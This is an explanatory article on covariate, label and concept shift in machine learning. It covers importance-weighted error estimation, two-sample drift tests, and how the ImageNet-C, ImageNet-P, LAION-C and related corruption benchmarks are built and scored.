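# Testing models under covariate shift with distribution-shift benchmarks and drift detection measures

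## What covariate shift is and what a test can tell you

Covariate shift is a change in a machine-learning model's inputs while the relation between those inputs and the correct answers stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) It matters because developers usually judge a model on a test set held back from the original data, and the score holds only for data of the same sort. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy was 70% there but 61% in Maryland. Maryland has a different mix of people, which is covariate shift. But a person of the same age and schooling may also have a different chance of being employed there, which would be a change in the relation between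 inputs and answers.

### Three kinds of shift

X is the input and Y is its correct label. P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each label for a given input.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes, but P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given inputs, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and now works at night. The images look different, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

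In label shift, the class proportions, P(Y), change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania give the example of a flu outbreak: more people have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) also starts from medical diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms.

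In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. Suppose doctors lower the reading at which they diagnose high blood pressure. A patient with the same reading as last year now gets a different label, and a model that learned the old rule misclassifies that patient.

These definitions overlap more than they seem to. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients at a clinic have flu, and 80% of flu patients cough, as do 10% of the others. A coughing patient then has a two in three chance of having flu. In an outbreak that gives half the patients flu, that chance rises to 89%, so label shift has changed P(Y|X) too. It still counts as label shift because P(X|Y) stayed the same. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) avoided the overlap by defining the terms causally. They reserved covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, such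 as card fraud, and label shift for problems where the label produces the inputs, such as disease. They also found that the terms were used inconsistently. One published definition of covariate shift required P(Y|X) to change, whereas the usual one requires it to stay the same. Anyone reading a test report should therefore check which definition it uses.

Shifts in both P(X) and P(Y|X) at once now seem more common than Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought. They considered these shifts rarer than the pure kinds and too hard to solve. But when a model is moved to a new hospital, the patients may be older, one disease may be more common and doctors may record diagnoses differently, all at the same time. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes one common mixture as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

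P(Y|X) can also change because variables are missing. A table of census answers omits the state of the local economy, so the same answers can go with different incomes in different places. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 172 pairs of distributions from 8 tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind. The conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), splits individual losses by cause. An income model moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points of accuracy, 89% of it from changes in P(Y|X). A health-coverage model moved from 2010 to 2017 data lost 6.4 points, only 13% of it from such changes. Among 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, the paper reports that the loss came mainly from changes in P(Y|X) in 80% of pairs in one passage and 87.2%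 in another, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to be more stable for images, because the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to name the object.

### How a change of mix changes accuracy

Covariate shift can lower a model's accuracy even when its output for each input stays the same. Suppose a model is right on 95% of group A and 75% of group B. If 90% of the people it is used on belong to A, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 75 = 93%. If the groups become equal in size and the accuracy within each stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85%. The 8-point drop is the change in group A's share, 0.4, times the 20-point gap in accuracy between the groups. A shift towards group A would have raised accuracy, and if the model were right on 85% of both groups, changing the mix would have had no effect. The harm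 from a shift in the inputs therefore depends on its size and on whether it moves towards inputs where the model is weak.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, bases its tests on a general version of this example. It treats training and test data as mixtures of the same groups with different weights. Some groups have a training weight of zero, as when a model is used at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The old test set provides no accuracy figure to reweight for such a group.

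Without groups, the same sum becomes an integral. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the reference sample, the data that stands for normal conditions, and q(x) the density of the new inputs. Let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and let r(x) be the average loss at input x. Under covariate shift r(x) is the same before and after, so the expected loss on the new inputs is

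E_q[ℓ] = ∫ r(x) q(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns this into an average over the reference data:

E_q[ℓ] = ∫ r(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx = E_p[ (q(X)/p(X)) · ℓ ]

This importance-weighting identity lets a tester estimate the error on new inputs from old labelled data by weighting each old case according to how much more or less common its kind has become. In the two-group example, 1,000 reference cases include 900 from A, with 45 errors, and 100 from B, with 25 errors. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The weighted errors total 25 + 125 = 150 in 1,000, which gives the 85% accuracy found above.

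The identity holds only if the reference data cover the new inputs, meaning that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) require the slightly stronger condition that the ratio q/p is bounded. When p(x) is above zero but small relative to q(x), the identity still holds but the estimate is unstable. If group B made up only 10 of the 1,000 reference cases, each would carry a weight of 50, and one more error among those ten would lower the estimated accuracy by 5 points. Even in the version with better coverage, weighting raises the standard error from about 0.8 points to 2.2.

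When coverage is adequate, the gain from weighting can be large. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) proved that weighted held-out losses give an almost unbiased estimate of the error under the new inputs. In a small simulation, choosing a model's settings with these estimates led to an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 using unweighted estimates. They knew both input densities in that simulation. In practice the densities are usually unknown, so analysts estimate their ratio, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from new ones.

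The reference labels can also be skewed. In a hospital, for example, only patients whose doctor ordered the blood test can have the label "raised troponin". Ulichney and Coston correct for this with a second weight, the inverse of the probability that a similar patient has a label. They tested this on intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. The method that corrected only for covariate shift was biased at every target hospital.

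For a mixed shift, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in loss into a covariate part and an outcome part. Suppose the mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50 and accuracy on group A also falls from 95% to 80%, because the labels there now follow a different rule. Overall accuracy drops from 93% to 77.5%. If we change the mix first and then the rule, covariate shift accounts for 8 points of the drop and concept shift for 7.5. In the reverse order, they account for 2 and 13.5. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who attributes "half the drop" to one cause needs to explain how they split it. Cai and colleagues measure the P(Y|X) part on inputs that are common in both places, since P(Y|X) can't be compared for an input that only one place contains. All of these splits require labels from the new data.

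### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

In the clinic example, suppose a crude model diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs. Normally, 24 patients in 100 cough, and the model diagnoses 88 of the 100 correctly. Then the number who cough rises to 45 in 100. At least three different events could produce exactly that input data.

| What happened | Kind of shift | Patients with flu, per 100 | Model's accuracy |
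|---|---|---|---|
| A flu outbreak | Label shift | 50 | 85% |
| Another clinic starts to refer its coughing patients | Covariate shift | 33 | 82% |
| A different virus makes patients without flu cough | Concept shift | 20 | 67% |

A monitor that records only coughs receives the same numbers in each row, so it can establish that the inputs have changed, but not which kind of shift changed them or how the change affected accuracy. Concept shift can also leave the inputs unchanged, as in the blood-pressure example, and then no measure of the inputs will detect it.

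Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled reference distribution and the new P(X), the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if some assumption about the shift determines a single new P(Y|X). Label shift and covariate shift with full coverage are both such assumptions, but they lead to different answers from the same data, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. Every method that estimates accuracy without labels depends on an assumption of this sort, whether or not its users state it.

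Ulichney and Coston note that without labels for the new data, nobody can test directly whether P(Y|X) is unchanged, as covariate shift strictly requires. When they altered P(Y|X) in simulated data, the bias of every estimator they tried grew with the size of the change.

More unlabelled data does not help either. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, proved a related limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. If nothing links the old data to the new, even unlimited new inputs cannot show how inclusive the sets must be for each class. A labelled sample can show this, but for ten classes, 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 57 labelled cases per class before it gives any useful limit. Accuracy is simpler to check. Randomly choosing and labelling 400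 cases is enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about 3.5 percentage points either way, and 2,200 cases narrow that to about 1.5.

### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before release, developers can test a model on shifted data for which they have labels. They may corrupt ordinary inputs, as ImageNet-C does by blurring photographs or adding noise, or exclude data from whole hospitals, regions or years from training. Such a test measures accuracy directly, so the limit above does not apply. If the labels come from the new setting, the measured accuracy also reflects concept shift. However, the test covers only the shifts that someone thought to include.

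After a model is released, labels for new inputs arrive late or never. For example, a lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approved, and only once the loans fall due. But the operator can immediately compare the new inputs, called the production sample, with the reference sample. Some monitors score the difference between the two, as the population stability index (PSI) does for a single variable. Others use a two-sample test to assess whether both samples plausibly come from the same distribution.

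The test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed (the null hypothesis). Suppose group B makes up 100 of 1,000 reference cases (10%) and 30 of 200 production cases (15%). A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.04, so an operator who raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 would raise one here. That threshold sets the false alarm rate, the share of tests that raise an alarm when nothing has changed, at 5%. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. For a true rise from 10% to 15%, power is only about 54% with 200 production cases and about 92% with 1,000, so the absence of an alarm from a small sample is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

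An alarm is also weak evidence that a shift is harmful. In the two-group example, a rise in group B's share from 10% to 15% lowers accuracy by one point. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the test would almost certainly detect a rise to 10.5%, which lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a point. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compare many detectors on image data and point out that distributions shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly. A shift is harmful if it lowers performance by more than a tolerance the operator has set, but a two-sample test on the inputs doesn't take that tolerance into account.

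In adversarial testing, a real or simulated attacker searches for an alteration that makes the model fail, so the result describes a worst case. A covariate-shift test instead describes average performance over a population that nobody chose in order to defeat the model. Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their detectors as a defence against adversarial attacks. Most of the detectors first compress each input to a few numbers, and an attacker can easily change an input without changing those numbers.

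Flagging single odd inputs is a separate task, in which an anomaly detector checks whether each input resembles the reference data. When the mix of groups A and B goes from 90/10 to 50/50, every new person still resembles someone in the reference data, so the detector may flag nobody while accuracy falls by 8 points. However, it should catch one garbled image among a million normal ones, which a comparison of the two samples will miss.

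## How ImageNet-C is built and scored

One way to get labelled data from a shifted distribution is to damage the inputs of an existing test set without changing their correct labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) did this to ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to create ImageNet-C. Papers from 2026 still report scores on ImageNet-C.

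### From clean photographs to 75 test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that models do not normally train on. They chose 15 types of corruption in four families, plus one extra type per family that developers can use for tuning.

| Family | Test types | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
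| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the 15 corruption types imitate a known fault. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and pixelation happens when software enlarges a small image. Each type has five severity levels, because the same damage can be trivial or overwhelming. That makes 75 damaged copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

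Real damage also varies at a given strength, so the algorithms include randomness wherever possible. Every foggy image, for example, has its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. Regenerating the images without that compression changes the test slightly.

The protocol lets developers train on ImageNet and any other data. They may also use ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, and distortions that aren't in the test set, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. This guidance is hard to follow for models trained on web images, many of which are already blurred or compressed. LAION-C is a newer benchmark meant to address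 this problem.

The four tuning types let a developer choose settings without using the 15 test types. Some papers now include the tuning types in the test score. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) averages over all 19 types on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 small test images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. If a developer has tuned on the extra four, this average partly measures performance on tuning data. Even without tuning, it isn't comparable with an average over 15. On ImageNet-C, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, has a mean error of 78.9% over the 15 test types and 78.1% over all 19.

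### Corruption error and mCE

For a corruption type c and a severity s, let E(s,c) be the model's top-1 error, the percentage of images for which its first guess is wrong. Let A(s,c) be AlexNet's error on the same images. The corruption error (CE) is the ratio of the two after adding up the five severities:

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE(c). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

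The table gives the published results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier with an error of 23.9% on clean images. The fourth column shows its error on each corruption, which is its CE multiplied by AlexNet's error. The last column is for the relative score explained below.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
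| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
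| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |
| Mean | 78.9 | 76.9 | 61 | 105.0 |

The 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, which gives a mean of 76.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7, and rounding each entry to a whole number can produce a gap this small. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images, and its mCE is higher because it expresses those errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. An mCE can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 104.4.

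Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because the corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. The division also makes a mistake on a brightness-altered image count 1.6 times as much as a mistake on an image with impulse noise. One extra percentage point of error raises the mCE by 100/56.5/15 = 0.118 on brightness and by 100/92.3/15 = 0.072 on impulse noise. These weights come from one 2012 network's error rates and don't reflect how often each corruption occurs or how serious a mistake is, although one can defend giving extra weight to mistakes on easy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do. With a baseline that is always wrong, the mCE becomes the plain average error, which weights every type equally.

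For each corruption type, the formula adds the error rates across severity levels before it divides. The severe levels, where errors are most common, therefore contribute more to both sums than the mild ones.

Testing many types of corruption matters because a fix for one can make another worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich put a denoising filter in front of ResNet-50, and its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. Their likely explanation is that the filter also removed fine detail from noise-free images, so the losses elsewhere outweighed the improvement that a test on noise alone would have shown.

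### Why mCE and relative mCE can disagree

A model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, so a falling mCE may reflect nothing more than better general accuracy. The relative corruption error therefore compares how much each model loses. It subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE(c) = 100 × Σ [E(s,c) − E_clean] / Σ [A(s,c) − A_clean]

Both sums run over the five severities, and the relative mCE is again the average over 15 corruption types. The formula in the 2019 paper doesn't make clear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity, but the published values fit only if it is subtracted at every severity. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, this gives (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0/45.1, or 104%, as in the table. Subtracting once from each total would give 83%.

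From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell 19.6 points, from 43.5% to 23.9%, while mean error on the corrupted images fell about 18 points, from 78.9% to about 61%. ResNet-50 is more accurate on both kinds of image, but corruption adds about 37 points to its error, compared with about 35 for AlexNet. The mCE therefore improved from 100 to 76.7 while the relative mCE worsened from 100 to 105. VGG-11, which came between the two networks, shows the same pattern more strongly, with an mCE of 93.5 and a relative mCE of 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

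That conclusion covers only one line of networks. In the same paper, DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-50 had a clean error close to ResNet-50's, at 22.9%, with an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. Two models with similar clean accuracy can differ a good deal on damaged images, which is a practical reason to run the test.

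The relative score also has weaknesses. A program that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on every image, so corruption doesn't increase its error and its relative mCE is a perfect 0. Its mCE, about 129, shows that it performs badly. Subtracting the clean error also makes the weights more uneven. AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under brightness changes but by 49 under impulse noise, so a point of error on brightness counts 3.8 times as much as one on impulse noise. One bad result can then noticeably raise the average. SqueezeNet has a relative mCE of 117.9, but without JPEG compression, where it scores 229, its average would be about 110. A report should therefore give the clean error and both scores. Effective robustness, a later measure, compares a model with the trend across other models instead of subtracting its clean error.

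### ImageNet-P and the stability of predictions

A classifier run on video may also change its prediction repeatedly while the scene hardly changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure this. From each validation photograph they made sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of slight change such as rotation, tilt or gradual brightening. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the previous one, for example by moving the picture a little to the left.

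The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the model's first guess changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = (number of changes between neighbouring frames) / [m × (n − 1)]

Noise has no natural order in time, so in the noise sequences each noisy frame is compared with the clean original. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the flip rates over the ten kinds of change.

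ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences that change the scale of the picture. This means its predicted label for the same object changed nearly five times, on average, in a sequence of 31 frames.

The flip probability formula doesn't use the correct label. A model that answers "toucan" to every image has a flip probability of 0, and so does one that gives the same wrong label throughout each sequence. The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. ResNet-18 has a better mCE than the older VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9) but a worse mFR (72.8 against 66.9). A low flip rate is useful to someone who needs steady output, provided a separate test has shown that the output is correct.

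### What leaving out severities does to a comparison

The protocol averages over all five severities. Much current work departs from this, especially research on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the unlabelled inputs it receives after training. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, gives mean error at severity 5 as the standard measure. *SPeaR* (2026), *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) and *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) all report severity 5 for their main corruption tests.

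A study can also use only some of the corruptions. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for erasing a concept, such as a watermark or a type of blur, from a model's internal representation of an image. To save computation, it uses 10 of the classes and concentrates on the most degrading corruptions, so its scores reflect bad cases rather than average ones. A tester might also consider dropping severity 5 because damage that heavy could hide the object completely.

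*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports accuracy at every severity of CIFAR-10-C, so we can see how each choice would have affected one comparison. The paper compares an unchanged classifier with three adaptation methods, including TENT, which adjusts a small set of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident.

| Severities in the average | Unchanged model (%) | With TENT (%) | Gain (points) |
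|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 13.3 |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7 | 88.1 | 10.4 |
| 5 only | 56.5 | 81.4 | 24.9 |

Reporting severity 5 alone nearly doubles the apparent benefit of adaptation and hides the cases in which it does harm. Each of the three methods lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, always at severities 1 to 3. In those cases the unchanged model was already right at least 90% of the time, so adaptation had little to correct. These cases matter to an operator whose cameras mostly produce slightly imperfect pictures.

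Leaving out severity 5 makes sense for images that nobody can recognize, because their original labels are no longer a fair standard and errors on them reveal little about the model. But the results with TENT suggest that removing every severity 5 image goes too far, at least on CIFAR-10-C. A model can only classify 81% of the severity 5 images correctly if most of them still contain enough information to identify the object.

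"Severity 5" also doesn't mean the same thing for every corruption. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) converts ImageNet-C's fog into metres of visibility, with severities 1 to 5 corresponding to roughly 110 to 55 metres. Even the strongest of these fogs was mild for the five small models tested, which answer questions about images. They stayed within 5 percentage points of their clean accuracy at every severity, and their accuracy fell halfway to chance only when visibility dropped to between 12 and 16 metres.

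The fog result calls for caution because the models chose among four answers, which is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The distances also depend on a computer estimate of depth from single photographs, so an error in its scale would make every distance too large or too small. The models would still have failed far beyond the benchmark's last level, because the error would change both distances by the same proportion.

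Papers also differ in the number of images and the kind of score. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) uses 5,000 images per corruption, a tenth of the full set. If the true error is 55%, the margin on one corruption is about 1.4 points either way with 5,000 images and 0.4 with all 50,000. Methods tested on the same 5,000 images share much of this sampling error, so comparisons within one paper are more precise than comparisons between papers. Huzaifa and colleagues report plain average error instead of the 2019 protocol's mCE, and *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports plain average accuracy.

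A reader who compares ImageNet-C scores from two papers without checking the severities, the number of corruption types and the formula may be comparing different quantities. In the 2019 results, an unadapted ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a mean error of about 61% over all severities, while in the survey by Maharana and colleagues it has a mean error of 82.0% at severity 5.

### What an equal average assumes about use

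Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each one occurs in the world. ImageNet-C includes no estimates of those frequencies. A plain average over the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity gives each the same weight and leaves out clean images, as if snow were as common as motion blur and every image were corrupted.

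A user who knows the conditions can estimate the error better by treating each corruption as a group and reweighting, as with groups A and B in the earlier example. Suppose that 70% of the images from a warehouse camera are clean. Of the damaged images, half have altered brightness, 30% have motion blur and 20% have JPEG damage. Using the errors in the ResNet-50 table, the error on the damaged images is 0.5 × 32 + 0.3 × 61 + 0.2 × 47, or about 44%. Including the clean images lowers the expected error to about 30%, roughly half of the 61% that an equal average gives. This calculation still assumes that the five severities are equally common, which is probably not true for a real camera.

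Weights can also change which model scores better. VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales signals inside the network, has a better mCE than ResNet-18, at 81.6 against 84.7. But ResNet-18 does better on pixelated images, with a corruption error of 80 against 85, so it is the better choice for someone whose pictures arrive as enlarged thumbnails.

No set of weights can account for corruptions that the benchmark leaves out. Maharana and colleagues point out that the benchmark has a fixed list of 15 corruption types, while real shifts are open-ended and often occur together. A camera can be dirty, out of focus and pointed into the sun at the same time, and testing one corruption at a time does not measure the combined effect.

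### Building a corruption test in another field

The same design works for any task where inputs can be corrupted without changing their labels. *AegisBench* (2026) uses it, with unusually careful severity levels, to test how well software finds people in aerial search-and-rescue images. A speech recognition benchmark would be simpler to plan, since adding traffic noise to a recording doesn't change the spoken words.

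The tester first lists the faults that the system will meet in use. Error reports, maintenance logs and the people who use the equipment are better sources for this list than a ready-made software library. *AegisBench* includes smoke and dust, which matter to a rescue drone. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech researchers concentrate on street noise, background chatter and wind because these are always present. If the logs also show how often each fault occurs, the tester should record that now, since it is needed to calculate the final average.

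Each fault then needs several strengths, preferably in a unit that engineers can measure on site, such as metres of visibility for fog or decibels for noise. *AegisBench* attaches a measurable image statistic to every corruption and requires its average to rise or fall steadily across three severities. Eight of its nine corruptions pass that check directly. The check matters because levels that look orderly may not be. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured the levels of many existing corruptions. For one camera fault, a black level set too low, a standard measure of signal quality was slightly better at level 2 (17.8 decibels) than at level 1 (17.6), although another measure showed the damage increasing at every step.

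Such a statistic orders the severity levels within one corruption but cannot make different corruptions equally hard. At the top severity in *AegisBench*, smoke and dust reduce image contrast to almost the same value, but the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people under one and 6% under the other. The levels in *AegisBench* also run from mild to severe but are not calibrated to measurements from real incidents, so a rescue team cannot use the results to predict how well the detector will work in a particular fire.

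*AegisBench* scales blurs and streaks to the size of the image, so that a given severity means the same thing for large and small images. It also derives the random part of each corruption from the image's identifier, the corruption type, the severity and one overall seed, so anyone can regenerate identical test images on another computer.

Before scoring any model, the tester has to find out whether people can still do the task. A direct check is to give people perhaps 100 items from each corruption at its highest severity, without the clean originals, and compare their answers with the labels. If they get 96 of 100 right on clean items and 60 on the noisiest ones, the tester should lower that severity or print the human score beside the model's. With 100 items, a human score near 90% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Image quality ratings can't replace this check, because a person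 may find a picture ugly and still name the object. *DistortBench* (2026) uses severity levels that run from barely perceptible to clearly visible and agree with human judgments of quality, but that agreement doesn't show whether people can still recognize the objects.

Some fields need this check for the mild levels too. A single typing error can turn "now" into "not" and reverse the meaning of a sentence. Stretching is harmless to a photograph of a frog, but in a medical scan it may change the measured size of a tumour and therefore the correct diagnosis. If the original label is kept in such cases, a model that predicts it will be wrong but scored as correct.

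Running the model on an empty input also helps. Fauzan and Surya included plain grey images and images from a different question, which showed how well the models scored without a useful view of the object. A silent recording serves the same purpose in a speech test.

Finally, the tester sets aside at least one corruption type per family for tuning and withholds the test types from the developers. For speech, the developers might tune on fan noise and be tested on street noise, chatter and wind. This separation matters because training on one type of corruption may not help with similar types. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to others. The results should show the clean error and the plain error for every type and severity, so that readers with different conditions can apply their own weights.

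## Checking that a corruption test is still new to the model and predicts real failures

Withholding the test corruptions from developers works only if the training data do not already contain them, and images from the web often do. A model trained on such images may score well on ImageNet-C yet fail on unfamiliar corruptions. A tester also needs to know whether the images a model gets wrong in a synthetic test are the ones it gets wrong when a real camera captures them.

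### Whether the model has met the corruptions before

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *LAION-C* for models trained on LAION, a family of very large datasets of captioned web images. They searched one version, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of damage. They also tested their models on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 groups of objects, and the better models' scores had flattened out, making them hard to tell apart.

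Their third piece of evidence is a distance between datasets, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network converts every image to a list of numbers, called features. The FID then compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in the two datasets:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

ImageNet-C lies at a distance of about 40 from LAION. The replacement that Li and colleagues built, LAION-C, lies at about 70.

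LAION-C consists of six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, each at five levels. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 groups, such as birds, boats and chairs, which makes about 131,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models on the benchmark. For comparison, 19 people each saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two seconds after each to pick one of the 16 groups.

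| Distortion | What it does | Highest model score (%) | Highest human score (%) | One model after training on the distortions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 78.2 | 78.7 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 93.6 |
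| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 67.4 |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. The highest human scores in the table averaged 55.2%, but they came from different people because each participant's session covered only two distortions. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images.

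Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions. The table supports this, but most of the models' lead comes from the last three rows. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background remains visible. A model can correctly classify a hidden boat from the surrounding water, but relying on the background would make it more likely to misclassify a boat on a trailer.

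### Why a hard test is not necessarily a new one

Li and colleagues argue that if models solve one test almost perfectly and struggle with another, the second is probably further from the training data. Their own results show that difficulty is only loosely related to novelty. The luminance checkerboard is as artificial as the other distortions, yet one model scored 98.6% on it without training on it. Stickers at the strongest level are hard mainly because so little of the picture is left. Even a model trained on these exact distortions classified only 14% of those images correctly, when guessing would give 6%.

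LAION-C is much harder than ImageNet-C even for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, which includes neither benchmark's distortions. In the 2019 results, this model classified about 39% of ImageNet-C images correctly, choosing among 1,000 classes. A better-trained version classified only 19.9% of LAION-C images correctly, even though it chose among just 16 groups. LAION-C's difficulty for web-trained models is therefore weak evidence that their training prepared them for ImageNet-C.

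The feature distance compares whole datasets, so rare images barely affect it. If one image in a thousand in LAION-400M were badly blurred, the mean and covariance would hardly change, but the model would have about 400,000 blurred examples to learn from. Part of the distance of 40 must come from ordinary differences between ImageNet photographs and web images. To separate that part, a tester would also measure the distance from LAION to clean ImageNet photographs.

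The look-alike images are the most direct of the three pieces of evidence. They show that the corruptions occur in the training data, but not how often or how much they raise the scores. The cleanest way to measure the effect on scores would be to train the same network twice, with and without the damaged images, but that would take a lot of compute at this scale. Exposure probably doesn't fully explain the high scores. On LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions, the strongest web-trained models scored far above six smaller networks trained only on ImageNet, which got between 19% and 33%. But the web-trained models are also larger and newer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

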